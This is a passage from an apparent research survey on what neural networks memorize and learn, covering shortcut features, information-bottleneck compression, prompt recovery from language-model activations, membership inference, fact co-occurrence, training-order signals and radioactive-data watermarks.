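Much of this memorized text would never appear in practice. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce with 95% certainty, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce about 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7% if small differences are allowed. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that exceeds the baseline and can be produced in a realistic number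 of attempts.

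## Which features a network learns and which it suppresses

Besides memorizing some examples, a network learns features, which are properties of an input that help it predict the answer for many examples. Several features often predict the same answer. In a collection of bird photographs, the shape of the bill or the pond in the background may identify a duck, and a network can lower its loss by using either. The core feature is the one that defines the class, here the duck's appearance. A shortcut is a feature, such as the pond, that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

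### Shape, texture and colour

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied which features a network learns and which it suppresses. They used artificial images to control how well each feature predicted the label. Each image showed one of ten shapes, filled with one of ten textures in one of ten colours. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify images by one of these properties, then used linear probes to decode all three from the activations in the upper layers.

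Probes could also identify features in untrained networks, whose weights were still random. From AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they identified colour perfectly. They identified shape and texture less accurately, but still far better than chance, with shape ahead of texture. On a second set of images, in which small copies of one letter formed a large letter, probes on the same layer identified the large letter and the small letter each more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance.

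Training a network to name one property raised the probes' accuracy for that property, unless their accuracy was already perfect. Their accuracy for the other properties fell but stayed above chance. A network trained to name shapes therefore still carried some information about colour, but less than before training.

Hermann and Lampinen then made two properties predict the label equally well. If every triangle is red and every trapezoid is orange, a network can name the shape from colour alone. After training, colour was much easier to decode than shape, and when shape and texture were paired, shape was easier to decode than texture. Probes on untrained networks gave the same ranking. The less decodable property was sometimes harder to decode after training than before, even though it predicted every label.

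Once the network predicts the labels from colour, the gradients are small and a better representation of shape would barely reduce the loss. This explains why the representation of shape doesn't improve, but not why it gets worse. It may get worse because strengthening the representation of colour overwrites activations that had carried shape.

A network can also rely on an easy feature over one that predicts the label better. The same researchers tested this with strings of 32 ones and zeros instead of images. A single layer of weights could compute the easy feature from the first 16 digits. The hard feature depended on a parity calculation over the other 16, so no single digit gave any clue to it. A five-layer network still relied mainly on the easy feature when that feature matched the label 80% of the time and the hard one matched it 90% of the time. The network could learn the hard feature,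 since it used that feature when the easy one predicted little.

Probes could read the easy feature fairly well even when it was unrelated to the label, but they could read the hard feature reliably only when the network used it. More flexible probes did little better. Yet a probe could still recover a single input digit from either half with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept much of the information about the digits without computing the combination that defined the hard feature.

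### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two reasons why a network might use a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label. If a feature is a number and its sign is the best guess at a label of +1 or −1, then:

predictivity = P(label = sign of the feature)

A feature's availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Hermann and colleagues changed availability in two ways. Amplification multiplies the feature's contribution to the input, as when an object takes up more of a picture. Nesting passes the feature through layers of random nonlinear transformations, which the network has to undo.

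A network that uses a shortcut isn't necessarily making a mistake, since the best possible classifier may give it some weight too. They therefore define:

shortcut bias = network's reliance on the shortcut − best classifier's reliance on it

Reliance is a measure of how closely the answers follow the shortcut compared with the core feature, over a grid of test inputs that includes cases where the two disagree.

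When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the amplified one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied on it more than on the core feature even though it was less predictive. In one set of experiments, where the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the core feature's amplification, deeper networks had a larger bias toward the shortcut. Networks with nonlinear units also had a larger bias than linear ones.

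A theoretical analysis of very wide two-layer networks gave a similar result. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, were biased towards the more available feature, but linear networks were not. In this analysis, a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of *a* × μ, where *a* is the amplification and μ increases with predictivity. For predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85, μ is about 1.28 and 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The derivation approximates the effect of the ReLU and assumes that examples within a class vary little.

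Hermann and colleagues also tested networks on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pictured against land or water. The bird predicted the label for 99% of the training pictures. As the background became more predictive, a ResNet-18's accuracy on pictures whose background contradicted the bird fell much further than an ideal classifier's would have. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour raised accuracy on these pictures. The network's use of the background therefore depended on the background's size and colour, as well as on how well it predicted the label.

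### Features learned at different speeds

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, explain shortcuts by how fast a network learns them. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the similarity of the network's gradients at two inputs, the K in Ren's formula. In a very wide network, the kernel barely changes during training. One can then split the correct answers into separate patterns, called eigenfunctions, which the kernel only multiplies by a constant. The constant is the pattern's eigenvalue, λ. If the network starts with an output of zero and trains on squared error, it learns each pattern independently:

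fraction of a pattern still unlearned at time *t* = e^(−ηλ*t*)

Here η is the learning rate. A pattern with a larger eigenvalue disappears from the error sooner.

Suppose two numbers describe each picture, one for the background and one for the bird. In 90% of the pictures, the background number is close to +1 for water birds and −1 for land birds, while the bird number is close to zero because the bird is hard to see. In the other 10%, the bird is clear and the background is neutral. All the numbers include random noise with a variance of 0.1. For a linear network, the result of Lim and colleagues gives:

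λ = noise variance + share of pictures × (size of the signal)²

The background has λ = 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 and the bird has λ = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the network learns the background five times as fast. When η*t* = 3, it has learned 95% of the background pattern and 45% of the bird pattern. It reaches 95% of the bird pattern only when η*t* = 15.

Longer training doesn't make the two features equal. The weight that the fully trained network gives each feature is:

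final weight = share × signal ÷ (noise variance + share × signal²)

The weights are 0.9 for the background and 0.5 for the bird. For a clearly visible water bird on land, the output is −0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4, so the network classifies it as a land bird. With a noise variance of only 0.001, the weights would be 0.999 and 0.990. The noise matters because the bird number is only noise in 90% of the pictures, and giving it more weight adds error to all of them.

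This linear network has a bias and the ones in the earlier theory had none, but the two results concern different setups. Hermann and colleagues varied how strongly a feature appears in each example and assumed little variation within a class. Lim and colleagues varied how many examples carry the feature, and the bias they found disappears as the variation within each group shrinks to zero.

Another explanation for shortcuts is that cross-entropy training keeps pushing the network's outputs further from the decision boundary, even after its answers are right. Lim and colleagues analysed a training method that penalizes large outputs to prevent this. As the penalty grew, the balance between features approached the balance produced by squared error, which still favours the shortcut.

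A test of the theory on a larger network, a pretrained ResNet-18, measured how closely different labels matched the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the shortcut labels matched these patterns better than the correct labels did. The measure can miss a shortcut if a stronger shortcut dominates the correct labels. The theory's exact formulas cover only linear networks.

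### Feature strength in language models

Experiments in 2026 measured the same kind of competition in language models. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to sort passages into two categories. In one case, every passage in the first category was in Spanish and contained code, and every passage in the second was English prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the model sorted by language.

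They did this for 663 pairs of features, drawn from a list of 37 that included tone, grammar, planted words and lying. Both features in a pair predicted the training labels perfectly, so predictivity can't explain which one the model used. A single number for each feature, its strength, was enough to predict most of the results:

log-odds of following A rather than B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

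Chess ratings predict the results of games in a similar way. To check the formula, the researchers left one pair out when estimating the features' strengths, then predicted which feature of that pair the classifier would follow. They were right for 92.4% of pairs when they fine-tuned the model and 96.5% when they trained a probe on its activations.

The strongest features included the passage's language and leetspeak, a spelling that replaces letters with digits. Lying, harmful advice, flattering agreement with the user and references to being an AI were among the weakest. A classifier trained to detect lies may therefore detect style instead if the lies in its training data also differ in style. Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model strengthened all four weak features, especially harmful advice.

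The ranking also depends on the training method. A feature's strength for a probe correlated closely with how far it moved the model's average activations, but its strength under fine-tuning correlated much less. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made fine-tuning favour it and had little effect on probes. Language models wrote most of the passages and AI agents ran most of the experiments. The researchers thought their overall picture had about an 80% chance of being right, but that at least one of their conclusions was probably wrong.

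Adding passages in which the two features disagreed and the labels followed the weaker one made the classifiers rely more on the weaker feature. The number of these counterexamples mattered more than their share of the data.

### Memorized exceptions

Counterexamples may fail to correct a shortcut if the network memorizes them. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025, *The Pitfalls of Memorization*) trained a simple classifier on inputs that had a core feature, a shortcut and, in some runs, random noise that was different for every example. The shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples, and the researchers scaled it up fivefold so that the classifier would learn it first.

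Without the noise, the classifier learned the shortcut and then made errors on the remaining 10%. Those errors pushed it towards the core feature, and it eventually classified new examples correctly. With the noise, it could identify each exception and memorize its label. The training loss fell to zero, so nothing pushed the classifier towards the core feature, and it kept following the shortcut on new examples.

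Bayat and colleagues proved that as the dataset grows, a linear model fits every training example, but the probability that it follows the shortcut on a new example approaches 1. The proof assumes very weak weight decay, a shortcut that the model learns quickly, and enough noise dimensions that no two examples have similar noise.

Photographs contain many incidental details that could serve as this noise. On Waterbirds, the estimated memorization scores were higher for birds on unusual backgrounds. The researchers then changed training to give more weight to examples that a separate network had misclassified when it hadn't trained on them. Accuracy on the group with the most errors rose from 72.6% to 88.1%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 90.4%. The memorization scores also fell. But the new weighting also emphasizes birds on unusual backgrounds, so the experiment doesn't show how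 much of the gain came from less memorization.

Feldman's long-tail argument, by contrast, is that memorizing rare examples can make a classifier more accurate. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* adds that memorization can protect a general rule. A penguin differs from other birds in many ways, and a network that memorizes it separately does not have to distort what it has learned about the rest. In both cases the network keeps the rule that fits the majority. This is useful if the rule also holds outside the training data and harmful if it is a shortcut, and the training loss can be zero either way.

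### Does training discard what is irrelevant?

Networks made some unused properties harder to decode in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, but didn't erase them. The information bottleneck theory predicts something stronger, that a good representation keeps only what is needed to predict the label. Let X be the input, Y the label and T the activations of a layer. The mutual information I(X;T) is the number of bits by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the input. The ideal representation minimizes:

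I(X;T) − β × I(T;Y)

The first term penalizes information about the input, the second rewards information about the label, and β sets the balance between them. In a bird species classifier, such a representation would keep the shape of the bill and discard the pattern of waves on the pond.

In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that ordinary training compresses representations in this way on its own. They had trained small, fully connected networks on a simple task with two possible answers. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) describes the two phases they reported: a fitting phase, in which the loss falls and I(T;Y) rises, and a compression phase, in which I(X;T) falls. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this compression helps networks generalize.

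Saxe and colleagues published counterexamples in 2018. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that they found compression in networks with tanh units, whose outputs level off at −1 and +1. When they used ReLU units, whose outputs can keep growing, they found it only in a final layer whose units level off. According to *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020), they also built a linear network that generalized without compression.

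Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure mutual information. In a network without randomness, different inputs usually produce at least slightly different activations, so an exact calculation would show no loss of information. The early experiments divided the range of activations into bins and treated all values in a bin as the same. For example, 1,024 equally likely pictures carry 10 bits of information. If each picture produces its own activations, the mutual information between pictures and activations, I(X;T), is 10 bits. If training then clusters the activations so that the pictures fall evenly into 16 bins, the estimate drops to 4 bits, even though the activations still differ from one picture to the next.

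Later experiments with ReLU networks gave mixed results. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists several in which compression appeared, including one where it appeared only with weight decay. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* presents evidence of compression in modern convolutional networks, using decoding models instead of bins to detect it.

Invertible classifiers are better evidence against the claim that generalization requires compression. One can always reconstruct the input to these networks from their activations. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) points out that they do not compress in the theory's sense. The ResNet paper suggests that they instead separate relevant from irrelevant information, and that only the final classification step ignores the irrelevant part.

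Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well a linear decoder can reconstruct a convolutional layer's input from its output, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This method avoids estimating mutual information. They then replaced the layer's trained weights with random ones and compared the scores. Averaged over layers, the trained weights scored lower in 10 of 13 networks. The differences ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet-18 trained on small images.

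In most networks, training made the input slightly harder to reconstruct. The amount of variety in a layer's input, relative to the layer's width, predicted this difficulty more consistently than training did. The score counts all variation in the input equally, so it doesn't show whether the part that became harder to reconstruct was irrelevant to the task.

### Language models keep the whole prompt

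Language models can solve their task while their activations keep all the information in the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, a property called injectivity.

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token activations as a function of the weights. For the usual smooth components of a transformer, this function is real-analytic, so it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with no volume. Some weights separate the two prompts, which rules out the first case. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving both prompts the same last-token activations. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it can't flatten a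 region with volume into a set without any, so the probability is still zero after any finite number of steps.

The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, random starting weights and step sizes between 0 and 1. Someone could break injectivity deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the activations for 100,000 prompts in six language models, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same.

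They then wrote a program that recovers a prompt from the activations at every position in one layer. It finds the first token by trying candidates until one reproduces the recorded activations, then does the same for each later token. It recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds. The program needs the activations at every position, although the theorem says that those at the last position already determine the prompt. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) says that recovery has a single correct answer and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of injectivity to a model's next-token probabilities.

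If a layer's activations determine the prompt, then the mutual information I(X;T) between the prompt and the activations is as large as it can be, and the layer has compressed nothing. But the theorem also covers a model with random weights, so injectivity doesn't come from training. The activations can contain a property of the prompt in a form that no simple probe can read and that the model doesn't use. The theorem concerns the prompt a model is processing, not its training data, so being able to recover a user's question from the activations doesn't mean that one can recover a training document from the weights.

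### Unused features and the examples that remain

The last layer of an image classifier usually computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the activations below it, so it can ignore a feature that those activations contain. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used this to recover core features from biased networks. They took a network trained in the ordinary way on biased data, froze every layer except the last, and retrained that layer on a small dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. For Waterbirds, that dataset has equal numbers of each kind of bird on each background.

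The retrained classifier makes fewer errors on birds with unusual backgrounds. The frozen layers must therefore already have represented the birds well enough for a weighted sum to distinguish them. So a classifier that relies on the background may still contain a good representation of the bird.

Last-layer retraining can recover only the features that the frozen layers provide, and Hermann and Lampinen found that training sometimes weakens a feature the network doesn't need. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve accuracy for the worst group, but the retrained classifier remains susceptible to shortcuts. Experiments of this kind also commonly begin with a network pretrained on ImageNet, so the network may have learned the core feature from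 the pretraining data and not from the biased dataset.

Making a network rely less on a shortcut does not remove the exceptions it memorized. Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, ran membership inference tests separately on the common and unusual groups in several datasets. They compared ordinary training with two ways of reducing reliance on shortcuts: minimizing the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, and retraining the last layer. The table shows the percentage of training pictures that the test identified, at a false positive rate of about 3% for Waterbirds and 0.1% for CelebA.

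| Dataset and group | Ordinary training | Worst-group training | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, common | 3.12% | 3.12% | 3.13% |
| Waterbirds, unusual | 30.91% | 31.06% | 33.20% |
| CelebA, common | 0.27% | 0.26% | 0.26% |
| CelebA, unusual | 4.61% | 4.56% | 4.77% |

The test did no better than guessing on the common Waterbirds pictures. It identified about ten times as many of the unusual ones, and neither method reduced this number. An auditor who looks only at a dataset's average could miss the difference between the groups.

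The memorization scores fit this result. On Waterbirds, they were nearly the same after ordinary training and after last-layer retraining, which leaves the earlier layers unchanged. Zhang and colleagues point to a 2023 finding by Maini and colleagues that memorization is spread across several layers, so retraining only the last one doesn't remove it. Worst-group training changes all the layers, but the scores for the unusual pictures were even higher, perhaps because the method emphasizes a small number of examples more. The membership tests were calibrated on models with ordinary training. Using them on the other models would more likely weaken the tests than strengthen them, so this mismatch probably doesn't explain why the unusual pictures remained so easy to identify.

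The gap between groups was absent in a collection of satellite images with 62 classes. When the researchers merged the classes into four, most groups became harder to identify, but the test still found about 6% of the images in one unusual group at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

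## What a model retains about frequency, order and source

Some properties belong to a training corpus as a whole and not to any single document, such as how often "France" and "Paris" appear together, which pages a model trained on first, and which of two websites was more often right. These properties can still affect the weights, because a pair of names that appears often produces many similar gradient steps, and later steps can overwrite the effects of earlier ones.

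### How often two terms must appear together

A fact such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet" has a subject, a relation and an object. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 24 relations, including countries' capitals and musicians' instruments, in three open models: OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. For each relation, they looked for a single linear map from subjects to objects:

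**o** ≈ W**s** + **b**

Here **s** is the model's activation vector for the subject in a middle layer, and **o** is the final vector from which the model computes its answer. The matrix W and the vector **b** come from eight examples of the relation. If the same W and **b** work for other subjects, one matrix multiplication approximates what many nonlinear layers do, and the model represents the relation linearly.

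The researchers then edited the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar". A relation's causality score is the share of such edits that succeed, so a high score means the linear representation affects the model's answers.

The score correlated strongly with how often the subject and object appeared in the same training sequence (r = 0.82), and less strongly with the frequency of the subject or the object alone (0.66 and 0.59). For the two larger models, the average score passed 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred 1,000 to 2,000 times on average. For OLMo-1B, it took about 4,000. It didn't matter when in training the pairs reached these counts. Relations with frequent pairs already had good linear maps after 41 billion of the 2 trillion training tokens.

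The threshold is an average over a relation, so it doesn't mean that each fact must appear a thousand times in the training data. A model can also recall facts without a linear map. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although star and constellation co-occurred only about 21 times on average. The causality score for that relation was 44%, so the model must often retrieve the constellation in a way the linear map doesn't capture.

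### Estimating frequencies in another model's data

Merullo and colleagues also used the linear maps to estimate how often a term had appeared in the training data. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on measures of how well each map worked. They then applied it to a different model without using term counts from that model's training data. Both training sets are public, so they could check the estimates. The table shows the percentage of estimates within a factor of ten of the true count.

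| Estimate | Using the linear maps | Using only the model's accuracy and confidence | Guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Objects, OLMo-7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Pairs, GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Pairs, OLMo-7B | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The maps helped most with single objects in GPT-J. Merullo and colleagues say that for pairs, the maps did barely better than guessing the average, which works fairly well because most pairs have similar frequencies.

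Individual estimates can be far off. For GPT-J, the method estimated that "Portuguese" appeared 845,406 times, compared with a true count of 561,005, but it estimated 974,550 occurrences for the constellation Boötes, which appeared only 2,817 times. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times, but the method estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. At best, an auditor could use the method to judge whether a topic was common in undisclosed data, not whether the data included a particular document.

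Frequency can therefore partly be decoded. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses anything like a count, although the linear maps that reveal the frequency affect its answers.

### What co-occurrence explains about facts

Many earlier studies found that language models recall a fact more reliably if its subject and object often appear together in the training data. That correlation doesn't show that appearing together causes the better recall. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does by changing the data and repeating part of the training.

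The researchers used early checkpoints of OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. For each stretch of training, they selected facts that the original model first got right at the end of the stretch and kept getting right later. They then retrained from the start of the stretch, after replacing every document that mentioned both the subject and the object of a selected fact.

Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer. When the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the object, accuracy fell to that baseline. When they moved documents that mentioned both the subject and the object forward from the next stretch of training, the model learned many facts earlier, but not all of them. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in any of these experiments, so the effects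 did not come from a general change in the model's ability.

Co-occurrence thus causes some of the learning. The cause of the rest is less clear because the second intervention was much larger, replacing 17 to 44% of the documents, compared with 0.5 to 5% for the first. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the model may also have learned from co-occurrences earlier in training, or from chains of documents that link the two names indirectly. Co-occurrence is also an unreliable sign that a document states a fact. They had GPT-5 judge a sample of the matching documents, and it rated most as on a related topic but only a fraction as containing enough information to answer the question.

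*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) met the same problem when it tried to keep facts out of a model's Persian training text. The model still predicted many of the facts correctly in Persian after the study removed every sentence containing both a fact's subject and its object, so the study then removed every mention of the subject. Its models had also learned facts from English text, which is another way they could learn a fact whose subject and object never appear together in the edited Persian text.

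Co-occurrence can also produce a bias that no document states. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", a model has to decide whom "she" refers to. Models do better on such sentences when the pronoun matches the stereotype of the profession. Nadkarni and colleagues swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned professions for which the model showed this bias, then repeated that part of the training. The swap changed less than 1% of the tokens and reduced the bias in both models tested.

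### Training without names

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) used a program to replace the names of people, places, organisations and other entities with placeholders throughout the pretraining data. For example, "Barack Obama was born in" might become "Person74 was born in". A name had the same placeholder throughout a document, but not across documents. The program missed about 10 to 13% of mentions.

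The team trained pairs of models, one on the original text and one on the anonymized text, and fine-tuned both for each test. On questions without supporting text, anonymizing the training data lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 34.1% to 2.9%. The result was the same when the questions kept their real names, so hiding the names at test time didn't cause the failure. When a supplied passage contained the answer, the anonymized models did slightly better than the ordinary ones, so they had learned to use information in a text without learning facts such as who was born where.

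Partial masking reduced accuracy less than expected from the number of visible pairs, so recall is not proportional to the number of co-occurrences. Accuracy was 20.9% with half of the detected names masked and 9.0% with three-quarters masked. If the program masked each mention independently, masking half the names would leave both names visible in only a quarter of the pairs, yet the model kept about three-fifths of its accuracy.

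Full masking removes names as well as their co-occurrences, and a model that has rarely encountered the word "Honolulu" can hardly give it as an answer. The near-zero score therefore shows that names are necessary for this kind of recall, but not that co-occurrence is sufficient. The largest models had 3 billion parameters, and no model was trained on more than 20 billion tokens.

Removing names later has much less effect, since a model can keep a fact long after it stops appearing in the training data. When Cohen and colleagues continued training an ordinary pretrained model on anonymized text, its accuracy fell from 34.1% to 28.5%.

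Two models trained identically on a fact may not recall it equally well. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) first trained one model on facts phrased as several kinds of request and another on the same facts phrased only as statements. Both models then trained on the same 1,000 new facts, all phrased as statements. The co-occurrence counts for the new facts were the same for both models, so any difference in retrieving them had to come from the earlier training.

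### The order of training

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, tested whether a model's activations carry information about when it trained on a document, even though the loss for that document contains no such information. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random aliases, so that the model could not draw on what it had learned about them in pretraining, and split the people into six groups. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about each group in turn, such as when the person with a certain alias was born.

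Afterwards they gave the model a question it had not trained on, such as what an alias means, recorded its activations, and averaged them over each group. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay on a nearly straight line in training order. Four separate runs with different aliases gave roughly parallel lines.

A linear probe could distinguish people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, even though it was tested only on people it had not trained on. Neighbouring groups were harder to tell apart, especially the earlier ones. Training on an old group again moved it to the "most recent" end of the line, so the line mainly reflects the latest exposure rather than the first. A group also moved further towards the recent end when the model trained on it for 15 passes instead of 5.

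The signal might have come from something simpler, such as greater confidence about recent material. The researchers checked this in several ways:

- Probes scored 50%, the level of chance, on a model without fine-tuning, on a model that trained on all the groups mixed together from the start, and when the probe's labels were shuffled.
- The team balanced the probe's training data on six statistics of the activations, including their size, so that early and late examples had the same mix of values. At most token positions, this lowered accuracy no more than discarding the same amount of data at random.
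- Balancing seven statistics of the model's output, including measures of its confidence, gave a similar result. Measures based on sampled continuations explained a few percentage points at most positions.

These controls show that the measured statistics can't fully explain the signal, but its cause remains unknown. The signal also persisted through 30 more passes over all six groups mixed together, after which the probe still scored about 63%. The training loss neither rewarded nor penalized keeping the distinction.

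The order of training can be decoded here, and a model can learn to report it. After extra fine-tuning to say which of two stages an alias came from, a model answered correctly for 79.8% of aliases it had not practised on. Krasheninnikov and colleagues didn't find that models use this information without such training. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters and, at about 85% accuracy, in the largest model they tested, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned with LoRA.

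The signal for a single training example was much weaker. When every person appeared in both training stages but with different questions in each, probes identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and mixed training erased the signal.

The order of pretraining data slightly changes larger models' outputs, and the change survives fine-tuning and can be detected by pooling many examples. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, 2025) uses the fact that models are more likely to memorize text from late in training. If a developer shuffles the data at random, an unrelated model's probabilities should not correlate with the order. The study tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the correlation between the probabilities and the original order gave a p-value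 of at most about 10⁻⁸.

Whether a model can answer questions about a fact can depend much more on how later facts are taught than on how that fact was taught. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained models on one fact and then on ten others. When the later facts were repeated statements, the models answered questions about the first fact correctly 8 to 9% of the time. When the later facts came as varied examples, the rate was 44 to 48%. How the first fact had been taught made little difference. Some models still gave the original statement a higher probability than before they learned it, even though they could no longer answer questions about it.

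### Text marked as coming from a reliable source

A model can also learn which sources are useful and respond differently to new text from them. The earlier *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) also gave famous people random aliases, but its training data included definitions. Each definition was made up of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag was one of two random strings, each standing for a different source.

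In the first stage, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. The answers fitted the person in the definition if it had the reliable tag, but not if it had the unreliable tag. For example, when xyz's definition had the reliable tag, the answer to a question about what xyz did was "queen". In the second stage, the researchers trained the model only on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and then asked it questions about those aliases.

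The model's answers fitted the definition more often if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, and the training loss was almost the same for both kinds of definition. The first stage had changed what the model learned from later text, which is why the researchers call the effect implicit meta-learning. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the effect as an inference from the training data to the hypothesis that one source is reliable.

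The reliability of a source thus affects the model's answers. When the tag was right for 95% of the people in the first stage, the answers depended more on the tag than on whether a definition fitted the other data. However, when asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable one. The researchers couldn't explain this, though the reliable tag did better when they combined the two stages. The effect appeared only when the name came last.

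Similarity between gradients, the K in Ren's formula, may help explain this effect. After the first stage, the gradient for a new definition was more similar to the gradients for questions about the same alias when the definition had the reliable tag than when it had the unreliable one. A training step on a definition with the reliable tag would therefore change the answers more. The effect was also stronger with small batches, which may encourage similar gradients, but this is weak evidence because large batches made the model worse overall.

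Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried to read the tag from the model's activations while it processed a question about an alias. A linear probe failed when the definitions used the usual order of tag, alias and name, even though the tag had affected the model's answers. The probe succeeded when the alias came first. A property of the training data can change behaviour without being linearly decodable, which is the reverse of the training-order result. The tag may have affected how strongly the model learned each definition without leaving a separate record of itself.

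In Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew stronger with size. It also appeared in Llama 2 7B, in a small transformer trained from scratch and in an image network. All these experiments used artificial data with explicit tags, so they do not show how much a model pretrained on the web learns to favour, for example, an encyclopedia over an anonymous forum.

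## Marks in images that survive training

A watermark that appears equally often in every class of picture leaves almost no trace in a classifier, because its effects on the weights roughly cancel. In *Radioactive Data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) put an ordinary invisible watermark on every training picture in ImageNet. Their test of the trained classifier gave a statistically significant p-value of 0.001, but few owners could mark an entire training set.

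The same researchers then designed a mark that survives training because it helps the network classify images. Each class gets its own mark, so a network can lower its loss slightly by learning that one faint pattern goes with herons and another with egrets. The marks are deliberately planted shortcut features. The researchers called marked data radioactive, after the tracers that doctors follow through a patient's body, and later work on text and image generators has kept the name.

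### A random direction for each class

A classifier's last layer receives a list of *d* activations, φ(*x*), that represents the picture *x*. It computes the score for one class as **w** · φ(*x*), where **w** holds the layer's weights for that class.

For each class, the owner of the data draws a random direction **u**, a vector of length 1 with *d* entries. Suppose the owner could add a small multiple of it, α**u**, directly to the representation of every heron picture. A training step on one of these pictures would then change the heron weights by:

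change in **w** = η × (1 − *p*) × (φ(*x*) + α**u**)

Here η is the learning rate and *p* is the probability the network gave to "heron". The φ(*x*) part differs between pictures and teaches the network what herons look like. The α**u** part is the same every time, so **w** gradually turns a little towards **u**. Other classes' marks barely interfere, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost perpendicular.

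In practice the owner can change only the pixels. Sablayrolles and colleagues therefore ran each picture through a pretrained network and used gradient descent to find a slightly altered picture *x̃* that minimizes:

−(φ(*x̃*) − φ(*x*)) · **u** + λ₁ ‖*x̃* − *x*‖ + λ₂ ‖φ(*x̃*) − φ(*x*)‖

The first term rewards moving the representation along **u**. The other two, with small weights λ₁ and λ₂, penalize changes to the pixels and to the representation as a whole. No colour value may change by more than 10 levels out of 255, and the typical change was about 2 levels, too little to see. Developers usually crop and resize pictures at random during training, so the method optimizes the mark over many random crops. The labels stay correct, so relabelling the pictures doesn't remove the mark.

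### Finding the direction in a trained network

A developer who trains a new network from scratch gets a new representation, and its activations have no reason to correspond to those of the network that made the marks. To compare **w** with **u**, the tester first has to translate between the two. The tester runs both networks on unmarked pictures and uses linear regression to find the matrix M that best satisfies:

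φ_new(*x*) ≈ M φ_old(*x*)

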